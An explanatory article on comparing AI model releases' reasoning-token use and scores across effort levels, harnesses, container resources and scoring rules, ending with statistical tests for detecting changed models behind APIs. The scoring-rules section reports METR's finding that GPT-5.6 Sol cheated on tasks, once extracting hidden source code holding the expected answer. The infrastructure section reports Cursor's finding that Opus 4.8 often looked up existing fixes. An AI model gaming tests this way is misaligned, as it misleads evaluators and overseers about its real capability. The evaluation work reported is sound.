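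| Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 | Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn at the same level, especially at xhigh and max |

Opus 4.7 thought less than Opus 4.6 at low effort and more at max, so whether Anthropic's models seemed to be thinking less could have depended on the effort level at which someone compared them. Thinking less at low effort did not necessarily make the answers worse. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.7 outperforms Opus 4.6 at both low and medium effort, sometimes with fewer tokens. The company calls the new levels "recalibrated" and advises users to experiment instead of keeping their old setting.

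Anthropic said at the launch of Opus 4.8 that the model's default, high effort, uses about as many tokens on coding tasks as the default on Opus 4.7 and performs better. But Opus 4.7 had two defaults, xhigh in Claude Code and high through the API, and the announcement did not specify which one was meant. If it was the Claude Code default, high effort on Opus 4.8 uses about as many tokens on these tasks as xhigh did on Opus 4.7, so the label has shifted by one level. If it was the API default, high effort uses roughly as many tokens as it did before.

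Opus 4.8, like Opus 4.7, follows low effort settings strictly. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* says there is "some risk of under-thinking" on moderately complex tasks at low effort, and recommends raising the setting when the reasoning looks shallow. A developer who upgrades from an older, less strict model and keeps effort low could see worse results and mistakenly attribute them to the new model's weights.

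For most of its recent models, Anthropic recommends that users do an effort sweep, running their own tests at each effort level before choosing a setting. Sweeping only the new model is enough to choose a setting for daily use, but comparing it with the old model requires sweeping both.

Comparing models at their default settings is no safer, as Opus 5.5 shows. Its lower default should by itself reduce thinking in a program that doesn't set an effort level. But Anthropic also reports that Opus 5.5 thinks more per turn than Opus 5 at any given level. The program could therefore use fewer reasoning tokens, more, or about the same number, and its developer would have to count them to find out.

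## Comparing thinking length between releases on the same tasks

Some new releases think less than the models they replace, and others think more. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, from its more expensive line for difficult projects, and GPT-6.2 Sol, from its cheaper line for everyday work. In several comparisons, these models use fewer tokens per task than their predecessors, and OpenAI advertises this. Several recent Claude models use more tokens per task than their predecessors.

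### The Agent Duel comparison

*OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (micjm, 2026), a blog post from 26 November, provides the most direct evidence that GPT-6.2 reasons less. micjm is building Agent Duel, which gives two models the same real task in OpenCode, a coding agent that runs models from many companies. Developers vote on the results, and their votes determine each model's Elo rating, a score that rises when the model beats an opponent.

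For each model, micjm compared the median number of reasoning tokens with the median for its opponents on the same tasks. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol looked "pretty normal". Their successors used far fewer reasoning tokens than their opponents and stood out among the 18 models with more than 100 eligible votes. Output tokens showed the same pattern.

| Change of release | Fall in reasoning tokens | Fall in output tokens |
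|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | p = 0.0064 | p = 0.022 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol to GPT-6.2 Sol | p = 0.00013 | p = 0.0055 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two releases really reasoned the same amount. The p-value is about 1 in 7,700 for Sol's reasoning tokens and about 1 in 160 for Astra's. The post doesn't name the statistical test.

A p-value also doesn't give the size of a fall. With enough duels, even a 5% drop could produce a very small p-value. The post shows sizes only as points on charts, and its text contains no percentages or Elo scores. One chart has 95% intervals for cost and Elo, which micjm calculated by resampling developers. This is sensible because votes from the same developer tend to be similar, so they provide less information than the same number of votes from different people.

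The results for output tokens are not independent confirmation if, as is usual, Agent Duel's output counts include reasoning.

### What matching on tasks removes and leaves

Matching models on the same tasks separates a change in the model from a change in the tasks, which Vanik's Claude Code logs could not do. Suppose GPT-6.1 Sol and its opponents each use 8,000 reasoning tokens on a typical task, and developers then start sending work that needs half as much thought. Every model's count falls to 4,000. A log of Sol's sessions would show a 50% decline, but Sol would still use as many tokens as its opponents.

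However, the opponents can change. GPT-6.2 had been out for nine days when micjm published, so all its public duels date from late November, whereas GPT-6 Astra came out in September. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google also released strong new models in November. At least one of these does far more work per task than its predecessor. On Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), a ranking based on about a million sessions, the median task takes an hour with Claude Fable 5.2 and half an hour with Fable 5.1.

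If new models raised the opponents' median from 8,000 to 12,000 tokens, a model that still used 8,000 would go from matching the median to being a third below it. This would exaggerate the fall that micjm reports. Comparing only duels from the same two weeks would reduce the problem, and duels between GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol would remove it.

The effort setting could matter even more. The post doesn't say which effort level the models ran at or whether both releases used the same one. On Arena's index, GPT-6.1 Sol costs $2.13 per task at max effort and $0.80 at medium, where it scores only nine points lower. If OpenCode uses OpenAI's default, a lower default for the newer release would look the same as a model trained to think less.

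OpenCode may also suit one release better than the other. Besides the new rule on dropping earlier reasoning from edited conversations, GPT-6.2 changed how top-level instructions are handled, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Sol*, a page in a software directory. A harness built for GPT-6.1 might therefore give the new model a different context. This could shorten the model's thinking or lengthen it, since a model that loses its earlier reasoning may have to repeat it.

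Providers also report reasoning differently, and a missing or partial count from one of OpenAI's competitors would distort the opponents' median. This distortion cancels out when comparing two OpenAI releases only if both faced a similar mix of opponents.

Finally, micjm chose to examine GPT-6.2 because people disliked it. If micjm planned from the start to test only these two models, all four p-values stay below the usual 5% threshold after Holm's correction for multiple tests. If the two models instead came from a search through 18 models on two measures, a cautious correction multiplies each p-value by 36, and only Sol's fall in reasoning remains significant (p ≈ 0.005).

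### Other measurements of GPT-6.2

Like micjm, OpenAI reports lower token use. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says both models give better results on demanding tasks "with fewer output tokens", so customers can do more within their usage limits. Altman called them "very token-efficient" in a launch post quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. micjm adds a comparison on users' own work, with reasoning counted separately.

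Most of OpenAI's published figures are costs, which depend on prices as well as token use. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI had also cut Astra's input and output prices by 20% and its cached input price by 60%. Even if GPT-6 Astra's whole bill had been for cached input, the price cuts alone would have reduced it only to 40% of the original, so the new model must have used fewer tokens or drawn more of its input from the cache.

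Arena's figures come from users' sessions, and all four models here ran at max effort:

| Model | Coding index | Median cost per task | Median time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,279 | $13.43 | 26.7 min |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,313 | $5.53 | 19.1 min |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1,241 | $2.13 | 20.8 min |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1,258 | $1.73 | 14.4 min |

The Sol comparison is easier to interpret because the two releases have identical token prices. The median cost fell by 19%, so GPT-6.2 Sol probably processed less text per task, though the reduction could be in input as well as reasoning. Astra's median cost fell by 59%. Lower prices could explain all of that only if about 97% of the old bill had been for cached input, which is unlikely when output tokens cost 50 times as much. The medians may come from different tasks, and GPT-6.2 had been public for only five days when Arena updated the index.

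A small test by Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, suggests that the direction depends on the effort setting. Willison asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle and publishes the cost of each drawing. The prompt is so short that nearly all of the cost is output, so dividing by the output price gives an approximate token count:

| Effort | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Change | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6.2 Sol | Change |
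|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | 3,670 | 2,890 | −21% | 3,660 | 2,410 | −34% |
| xhigh | 6,770 | 4,430 | −35% | 5,390 | 6,740 | +25% |
| max | 12,640 | 22,180 | +75% | 13,480 | 13,690 | +2% |

Both new models used fewer tokens at high effort, but Astra used far more at max effort. These counts include code as well as reasoning, and each comes from a single drawing, so some of the changes may be due to chance. Someone who tested Astra only at max effort could have concluded that OpenAI's models were thinking more.

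### Is GPT-6.2 underthinking?

In the post, micjm calls the two models "underthinking outliers". The token counts support calling them outliers. Underthinking means reasoning so little that the answers suffer, so showing that the models underthink requires evidence that quality fell and that more reasoning would restore it.

The evidence on quality is mixed. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), both models improve on the company's Intelligence Index, but neither improves on its index for coding agents.

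| Measure | GPT-6.2 Astra against GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol against GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | +5 | +2 |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | no change | −3 |
| Arena Coding Index | +34 | +17 |
| Arena task completion | −21 | – |
| Agents' Last Exam (OpenAI's figure) | +5.2 | – |

If GPT-6.2 Astra were thinking too little in general, it should also have scored lower on hard science and reasoning questions, but it did especially well on them. It also ranks first on GDPx, a set of 206 difficult tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology, with 19.3% against 16.4% for Claude Fable 5.2. That lead could be chance, but both models are well ahead of the best Gemini model, at 10.9%. Software engineering is the exception. Kan and colleagues call Astra bad at it, and micjm also observed the drop in reasoning in a coding agent.

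The best evidence for underthinking is GPT-6.2 Sol's 14-point fall on SWE-Atlas-QnA, a set of questions about code. Artificial Analysis found that the new model was more likely to leave key facts out of its answers. It may have investigated the code less thoroughly, or it may have found the facts but written a shorter answer, much as Claude did when Anthropic limited the length of its text. Comparing the reasoning and tool calls with the final answers could show which happened.

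The coding runs were already at max effort, so users can't recover those points by raising the setting. It is also unclear whether more effort would help, because xhigh effort beat max by three points on the same coding index in an earlier round of tests on GPT-6.1 Sol.

Arena's task-completion score also gives some support to micjm, since GPT-6.2 Astra scores lower on it than GPT-6 Astra despite having a higher overall index. But the score doesn't show why a model failed to complete a task.

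Only some of the complaints at launch suggest short thinking. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers found the models abandoned assignments too soon, got stuck in unproductive loops and wrote confusing summaries. Stopping early would lower the token count, but loops would raise it. The testers also praised Astra for finding problems that other models had missed.

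Willison quotes a complaint from the developer Theo Browne, who had asked for a new video game level. Two hours in, the model stopped to ask which of two obscure file names one of its helper agents should use. Mowshowitz describes this kind of behaviour as high intelligence with little wisdom, because Astra can solve very hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. Kan and colleagues similarly argue that social media opinions reflect how pleasant a model is to work with more than how capable it is.

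Some of the early reviews may not describe the released models. Sottiaux said that OpenAI had made substantial changes in the three or four days before launch and that some reviewers had missed them. This is less of a problem for Agent Duel's results if they come from the public versions.

A direct test would be to run GPT-6.2 Sol on new Agent Duel tasks at an effort level chosen at random for each task. If developers preferred the higher-effort results by a wide margin, and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no such gain at the same settings, "underthinking" would be a fair description. If the votes hardly changed with effort, the new model would just need less thinking.

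### Token efficiency as a selling point

OpenAI had been promoting lower token use for months before GPT-6.2. When it launched GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, Altman told CNBC that the model was 54% more token-efficient on agentic coding, according to Gizchina's *OpenAI’s New GPT-5.6 Sol Wants to Fix AI’s Biggest Cost Problem* (2026). The article presents the efficiency gain as a way for businesses to cut their computing bills.

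The 54% figure is ambiguous. If the model used 54% fewer tokens for the same work, a job that had taken 100,000 tokens would take 46,000. If it did 54% more work per token, the job would take about 65,000. Gizchina's wording supports the first reading, since it also says the model cuts "token waste by 54%". Either way, the claim covers coding agents, not ordinary questions, and it doesn't separate reasoning tokens from other tokens.

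The next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, again used fewer tokens, but the size of the saving depended heavily on the kind of work. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol, both at max effort. On the Coding Agent Index, using OpenAI's Codex harness, Astra scored two points higher with a third of the tokens. On the Intelligence Index, the two models tied at 61, and Astra used about 10% fewer output tokens.

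Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token, but only 75% more per task on the Intelligence Index. At constant prices, the cost per task would have been 30% lower. A 10% cut in output can't account for that, so much of the saving must have come from the input, perhaps because the model took fewer steps or reused more cached text. Even the threefold saving in Codex may have come partly from reading fewer files, as well as from less reasoning.

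These tests offer some support to a user who felt in September that GPT-6 Astra was working less hard than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra used fewer tokens than Sol, and its Elo rating was about 80 points lower on GDPval-AA, which covers professional tasks from 44 occupations. On the standard Elo scale, a model rated 80 points lower wins about 39% of direct comparisons. Astra also scored two or three points lower on tests of customer support, scientific programming and reading long documents.

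But it gained about 80 Elo points on AA-Briefcase, which simulates office projects lasting several weeks, and six points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. It also made up answers far less often when it couldn't answer a factual question, with a hallucination rate of 51%, against 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The weights changed too, so the results don't show that shorter reasoning caused the losses.

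Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one capability score, also found an overall improvement. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). A new model can therefore use fewer tokens and still be more capable than the previous one. It may not use less computing power, though, because larger models generally do more computation for each token. Astra's higher price may partly reflect a larger model.

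### The trend since 2025

Token use has not fallen steadily, even among OpenAI's models. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, used 250 million tokens on GDPval-AA, up from 40 million for GPT-5.1, according to chainew, a site that relays Artificial Analysis' results. GPT-5.2 took first place with an Elo rating of 1,474, and the cost of running the test rose from $88 to $620. The GPT-5.2 run cost about $2.50 per million tokens, far below the model's output price of $14, so most of the tokens were probably input. GPT-5.2 therefore did much more work than GPT-5.1, but it did not necessarily do six times as much thinking.

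Among the cheaper models, token use rose again in September 2026. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol, which replaced GPT-6 Sol after a week, used 10 to 30% more output tokens, depending on the effort level. It scored four points higher on the Intelligence Index, but its cost per task at max effort fell from $1.05 to $0.72. OpenAI had halved the price of cached input and left output prices unchanged. A comparison based on cost alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that the newer model was thinking less.

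| Release | Compared with | Test | Token use | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.1 | GDPval-AA | about 6 times as many tokens | higher |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Coding Agent Index | a third as many tokens | +2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Intelligence Index | about 10% fewer output tokens | no change |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | Intelligence Index | 10–30% more output tokens | +4 |

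Each row compares two models on the same version of a test. Joining the rows into one curve would be a mistake, because Artificial Analysis keeps changing the Intelligence Index. In September 2026, it removed GPQA Diamond, which had become too easy for the best models, and added long office projects and questions about large PDF documents (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

GPT-6 Astra's results show how much such changes matter. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* reports that the model scored 61 at max effort on version 4.1.1 of the index, generating 42 million output tokens at $1.67 per task. A later Artificial Analysis listing gives the same model a score of 57, with 54.3 million tokens at $6.24 per task. Comparing these results without accounting for the change of test would make the model appear to think 29% more and perform worse.

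Dividing by the median of all models doesn't solve the problem either. GPT-6 Astra used 68% of the median number of tokens in the first listing and 83% in the second.

Anthropic's recent models have mostly moved towards using more tokens. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first on the Intelligence Index in September with a score of 66, but Artificial Analysis noted that it used more tokens and that a 75% cut in the price of cached input only partly offset the added cost. Later that month, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 56 and used more output tokens per task than any model Artificial Analysis had previously measured.

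In Arena's coding sessions, the median cost of a task nearly doubled between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, from $16.98 to $33.11, although Willison notes that Anthropic had cut the list price by a fifth. The coding index rose from 1,263 to 1,487, a far larger gain than either GPT-6.2 model made over its predecessor. Arena doesn't separate thinking from tool calls, so the extra cost could come from either.

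## Experiments that change the harness and keep the model

A new harness can change a model's score and token count more than many new releases do, with no change to the weights. The clearest measurement is in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set of games in the benchmark's official harness and 38.3% in OpenAI's version, where it used about a sixth of the output tokens.

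ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit. Players aren't told the rules or the goal. After each move, the model receives a 64-by-64 grid of colour codes and has to work out what the move did. The score compares the number of moves the model needs with a human baseline, so it penalises wasted moves but not long thinking. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

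### Retained reasoning and compaction

The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move but kept its past moves and some brief notes. Suppose that on move 12 the model works out that a blue tile opens the blue door, and plans a route to the tile. On move 13 both the rule and the plan are gone. The model has to study the grid and the list of moves again, and it may arrive at a different rule and abandon a good plan.

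OpenAI's API can keep the reasoning in the conversation instead. With this setting on, Sol thought for less time before each move and followed more coherent strategies.

In a hypothetical game of 100 moves, a model that spends 1,500 reasoning tokens working out the game again on every move, because the harness deletes its old reasoning, uses 150,000 tokens. If the harness keeps the reasoning, the model might spend 1,500 tokens on each of the first five moves and 200 on each of the rest, for a total of 26,500. Median thinking per move would fall by 87%, although the model is the same and probably plays better. The caching fault in Claude Code deleted old reasoning in much the same way.

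Sol also lost its record of earlier moves because the harness dropped the oldest messages whenever the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, a method called rolling truncation. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the conversation could hold at most 42 grids. Anything Sol discovered on move 3 would be dropped by about move 45.

Compaction also removes the grid from move 3, but unlike deletion, it leaves a summary that can record what the grid showed. Summaries lose detail, which fits the drop in accuracy that OpenAI saw in Codex after repeated compaction.

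The figures of 38.3% and one sixth are for both settings together. OpenAI's version also allowed 175,000 tokens instead of 175,000 characters. OpenAI says this makes little difference, because most of the text is grids and its tokenizer turns each grid character into one token.

### Two sets of games

OpenAI's post also quotes a score of 7.8% for Sol. That score comes from the semi-private set, the games that ARC Prize keeps off the internet and uses for its verified leaderboard. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists Sol's scores as 7.78% on the semi-private set and 13.33% on the public one. OpenAI's settings therefore raised the score on the same public games just under threefold, from 13.33% to 38.3%. Comparing 38.3% with 7.8% would make the gain look almost fivefold because the two scores come from different sets of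 games.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* makes this comparison. It also compares Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, which is probably a semi-private score too. If so, the two models played different games in different harnesses.

No simple correction converts scores on the public games into scores on the semi-private ones. Sol scored lower on the semi-private games, even though the public games are harder according to ARC Prize's testing policy.

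Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema. In it, the model writes the rules of each game as a program, checks the program against past moves and uses it to plan. With Schema, Sol scored 95.35% on the public set. The researchers reran every game that scored below 80 at a higher effort setting and kept the better result. This can only raise the total, but it is unlikely to explain most of the increase from 13% to 95%. ARC Prize has not verified the score.

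### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC Prize now tests some models in two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every provider and lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own features for managing context, such as retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives these results on the semi-private set (costs to the nearest $100):

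| Effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

Going from medium to max effort added 24 points in the standard harness but almost none in the adapter, because medium effort already solved nearly everything there. Effort can therefore seem important or almost irrelevant for this model, depending on the harness.

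Astra also cost less to run at higher effort, because it needed fewer moves to finish a game and so made fewer calls and used fewer tokens overall. Thinking per move can therefore rise while thinking per game falls.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter still gave 96.7% with effort set to "none". There should be little or no private reasoning to retain at that setting, so compaction or the fuller record of moves probably accounts for much of the adapter's advantage.

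ARC Prize also compared token use on 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses. Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. The saving is smaller than the one OpenAI reported for Sol, perhaps because this comparison leaves out failed attempts, which can use a great many tokens.

News reports at the launch often compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which had done so itself, later noted that Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is still a very large gain over Sol's 7.8%, provided that ARC Prize did not change that harness between the two tests.

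### Whose harness to use

ARC Prize wants a common harness because it is trying to measure the model's general intelligence, and a harness built for a particular test contains some of its designers' intelligence. The Decoder reports that, in work with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a handmade harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. A strategy written by people had solved the first game but did not transfer to the second.

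OpenAI argues that its models learned to work with their earlier reasoning available, and that ChatGPT and Codex supply it. A harness that deletes this reasoning tests the model under conditions that few users of those products encounter. It can also mislead people about why the model fails. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays to find where the models misunderstood the games. OpenAI saw similar confusion in Sol and, when it later looked at the settings, traced much of it to the harness.

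ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted part of this argument. He rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but allows general API settings that any customer can use. Retained reasoning and compaction fit that description, though Schema probably does not. He calls using different settings for different providers "a potential parity issue" but accepts it if testers report the settings and the cost.

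The boundary between model and harness may also move. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical report, predicts that the best general ideas from harnesses will end up inside the models. Its example is chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its steps before answering. The technique began as outside software around GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1.

Testing in the provider's harness is more useful for someone choosing a coding product, since it is close to what they will use. But Epoch AI warns that products such as Claude Code make results harder to reproduce. A product's harness changes often, so scores from March and June may come from different software even if both testers used "Claude Code". To find out whether a new model release is worse than an earlier one, a tester can use any harness, as long as it is the same for both.

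### Two models in two harnesses

A provider often releases a new model and a new harness together. Suppose the old model scored 60 in the old harness and the new model scores 70 in the new one. Finding out how much of the published ten-point gain comes from the model takes two more tests: the old model in the new harness, and the new model in the old harness.

| Invented scores | Old harness | New harness | Effect of the harness |
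|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 | 66 | +6 |
| New model | 58 | 70 | +12 |
| Effect of the model | −2 | +4 | |

The new model is two points worse in the old harness but four points better in the new one. A developer who upgrades the model but keeps the old harness will see a decline, while the provider truthfully reports a gain.

The published ten-point gain can be split in two ways. Changing the harness first adds six points, and then changing the model adds four. Changing the model first lowers the score by two points, and then changing the harness adds twelve. Neither order is more correct, so the model's effect has no single value here.

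The interaction is the amount by which the model's effect differs between the harnesses:

interaction = (70 − 66) − (58 − 60) = 4 − (−2) = 6

Subtracting one harness effect from the other gives the same interaction, 12 − 6 = 6. If the interaction were zero, the new model would gain or lose the same amount in both harnesses, and testing in either one would be enough. When the interaction is large, testers should report the model effect in each harness, because the average of the two, one point in this example, doesn't match the change that either group of users would see.

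The interaction is harder to measure than a simple difference because it combines four noisy scores instead of two. If the scores are independent and equally noisy, the interaction's standard error is about 1.4 times that of a simple difference.

Anthropic's April test of the length limit in Claude Code used this design. Both models lost about 3%, which suggests that the limit's effect depended little, if at all, on the model.

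ARC-AGI-3 now offers a larger real example. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports both scores for GPT-6.2 Astra:

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (best effort level) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Effect of the model | +7.6 | +0.1 |

The interaction is −7.5 points, but it provides little evidence about the models because GPT-6 Astra's score with the adapter was already close to the maximum. ARC Prize also uses a single run for each result, and Faisal doesn't give the effort level for GPT-6.2. On these games, at least, the new model shows no sign of the damage that "underthinking" would cause.

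Comparing the two models across columns would give meaningless results. Comparing GPT-6 Astra with the adapter to GPT-6.2 Astra without it would suggest a drop of 30 points, while comparing GPT-6 Astra without the adapter to GPT-6.2 Astra with it would suggest a gain of 37. This mistake is easy to make when a headline gives only one number, as in TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

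The same table can also be used to compare token counts. Agent Duel, for example, ran GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol only in OpenCode. Running both releases in OpenCode and in Codex, on the same tasks and at the same effort, would show whether the fall in reasoning tokens is general or depends on the harness.

### When the old model has been retired

Once a provider retires a model, nobody can run it in the new harness. But a tester who has kept the old harness can still run the new model in it. In the invented example, the new model scores 58 in the old harness, where the old model's archived score is 60. If the tasks, settings and scoring are unchanged, the 2-point drop is a fair estimate of the model's effect in that harness.

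Assuming that the new harness helps both models equally sets the interaction between model and harness to zero, and filling in the missing score this way can reverse the conclusion. Here, the old model would have scored 66 in the new harness, four points below the new model's 70. The new model gained twelve points from the harness, and assuming the same gain for the old model would put it at 72, two points above the new model.

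Another model that is still available can give only a rough estimate of the new harness's effect. On ARC-AGI-3, the provider's adapter added 37 points for GPT-6 Astra and 48 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which rose from 49.8% to 97.5%. Some of the difference between the two gains comes from the ceiling on scores and from the adapters themselves, since each provider has its own.

A cloud platform may still serve the old snapshot, so it is worth checking. If none does, the tester can only compare two complete systems and should describe the comparison that way. The best time to run the missing test is before the old model's retirement date, while both models are available.

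### Computing resources

Coding benchmarks add another layer of software by running the agent in a container, an isolated environment with limited processor time and memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measures how much those limits matter by running one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and varying only the container's resources.

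At the strictest setting, the system shut down any container that exceeded the task's recommended resources, even briefly, while the loosest setting had no resource cap.

| Resources | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times that amount | 2.1% | no clear difference |
| No cap | 0.5% | +6 points |

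Raising the memory limit to three times the recommended amount prevented many crashes but barely changed the success rate, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Raising it further reduced errors by another 1.6 points and increased success by almost four points. Fewer crashes can't explain all of that increase, but the agent could also now use methods that need a lot of memory.

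On one task, for example, some models begin by installing a large set of Python packages for data analysis, and under a tight memory limit the container runs out of memory before they finish. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and stay under the limit. The effect of a resource limit can therefore depend on the model, just as the effect of a harness can. If a new release uses the heavier method, a tester with small containers will see a decline that a tester with large ones does not. Crashes also lower the token count by ending runs early.

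The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. Giving the agent five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points, across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below three points until testers have documented and matched their setups. Scores also vary by chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

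Infrastructure problems can also remove tasks from a test. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of technical difficulties. A model that solves 70% of 477 problems could have scored between 66.8% and 71.4% on all 500.

Access to answers matters more than memory does. Cursor, which makes a code editor, found that in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the existing fix instead of working it out. When Cursor sealed the projects' history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Composer 2.5 lost almost seven points more than Opus 4.8, so the effect of the restrictions depended on the model. Looking up a fix probably also takes less thinking than deriving one, so a tester who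 blocks lookups between two releases might see the newer one think longer.

### Scoring rules

A score can change even if every run stays the same. In June, METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

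METR's estimate depended on what it did with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though both come from the same runs of the same model. Much of this gap comes from the long tasks. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, as The Decoder notes, so a few runs can change the estimate a lot. Excluding the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

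The choice of scoring rule can also reverse a comparison between releases if one cheats more than the other. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, the old release solves 60 honestly and passes ten more by cheating, while the new one solves 65 honestly and passes one more by cheating. The old release leads 70 to 66 if cheated passes count, but trails 60 to 65 if they don't.

| Invented case | Old release | New release | Change |
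|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating counts as success | 70% | 66% | −4 |
| Cheating counts as failure | 60% | 65% | +5 |
| Tester leaves out cheating runs | 66.7% | 65.7% | −1 |

If a provider trains a model to stop cheating, the model's score can fall on a benchmark that doesn't check for cheating. METR adds that the prompts in the harness and the wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats, so changing the harness may also change the results in this way.

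Testers can correct for a change in scoring more easily than for a change in harness. If they have kept the full transcripts of the old model's runs, they can rescore both releases under one rule, even after the provider has retired the old model.

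## Statistical tests for a changed model behind an API

An outsider can look for a changed model by collecting its outputs on two dates and checking whether both sets could plausibly have come from the same source. This requires no scoring, so it avoids arguments over scoring rules, but it can't show whether the answers got worse. Some versions are cheap enough to run every hour.

### The hypothesis test

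Call the model's parameters θ₀ on the first date and θ₁ on the second. The tester sees neither, only the text that the API returns. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, state the problem as a choice between two hypotheses:

H₀: θ₀ = θ₁ (the model is the same)

H₁: θ₀ ≠ θ₁ (the model has changed)

An unchanged model gives varying answers, so one unusual reply doesn't show that the model has changed. The tester compares two sets of outputs, which requires a measure of the distance between them and an estimate of how large that distance gets by chance. A permutation test provides the estimate. The tester pools all the outputs, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of the original sizes and measures the distance again, repeating this many times. If only 10 of 1,000 shuffles produce a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value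 is 0.01.

A small p-value shows only that the outputs have changed. The cause could be a change to the serving stack or an added system prompt rather than a change to the model's parameters.

An earlier version of this approach compares whole passages of text. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) had models continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia for up to 50 tokens, about ten times each, and counted how often two continuations had the same token in the same position. If matches are more common within each model's continuations than between the two models' continuations, the models probably differ. In simulations, the test detected a typical alteration, such as storing the weights at lower precision, 77.4% of the time. In summer 2024, the test found that 11 of 31 commercial services for Meta's Llama models differed from the weights Meta had published.

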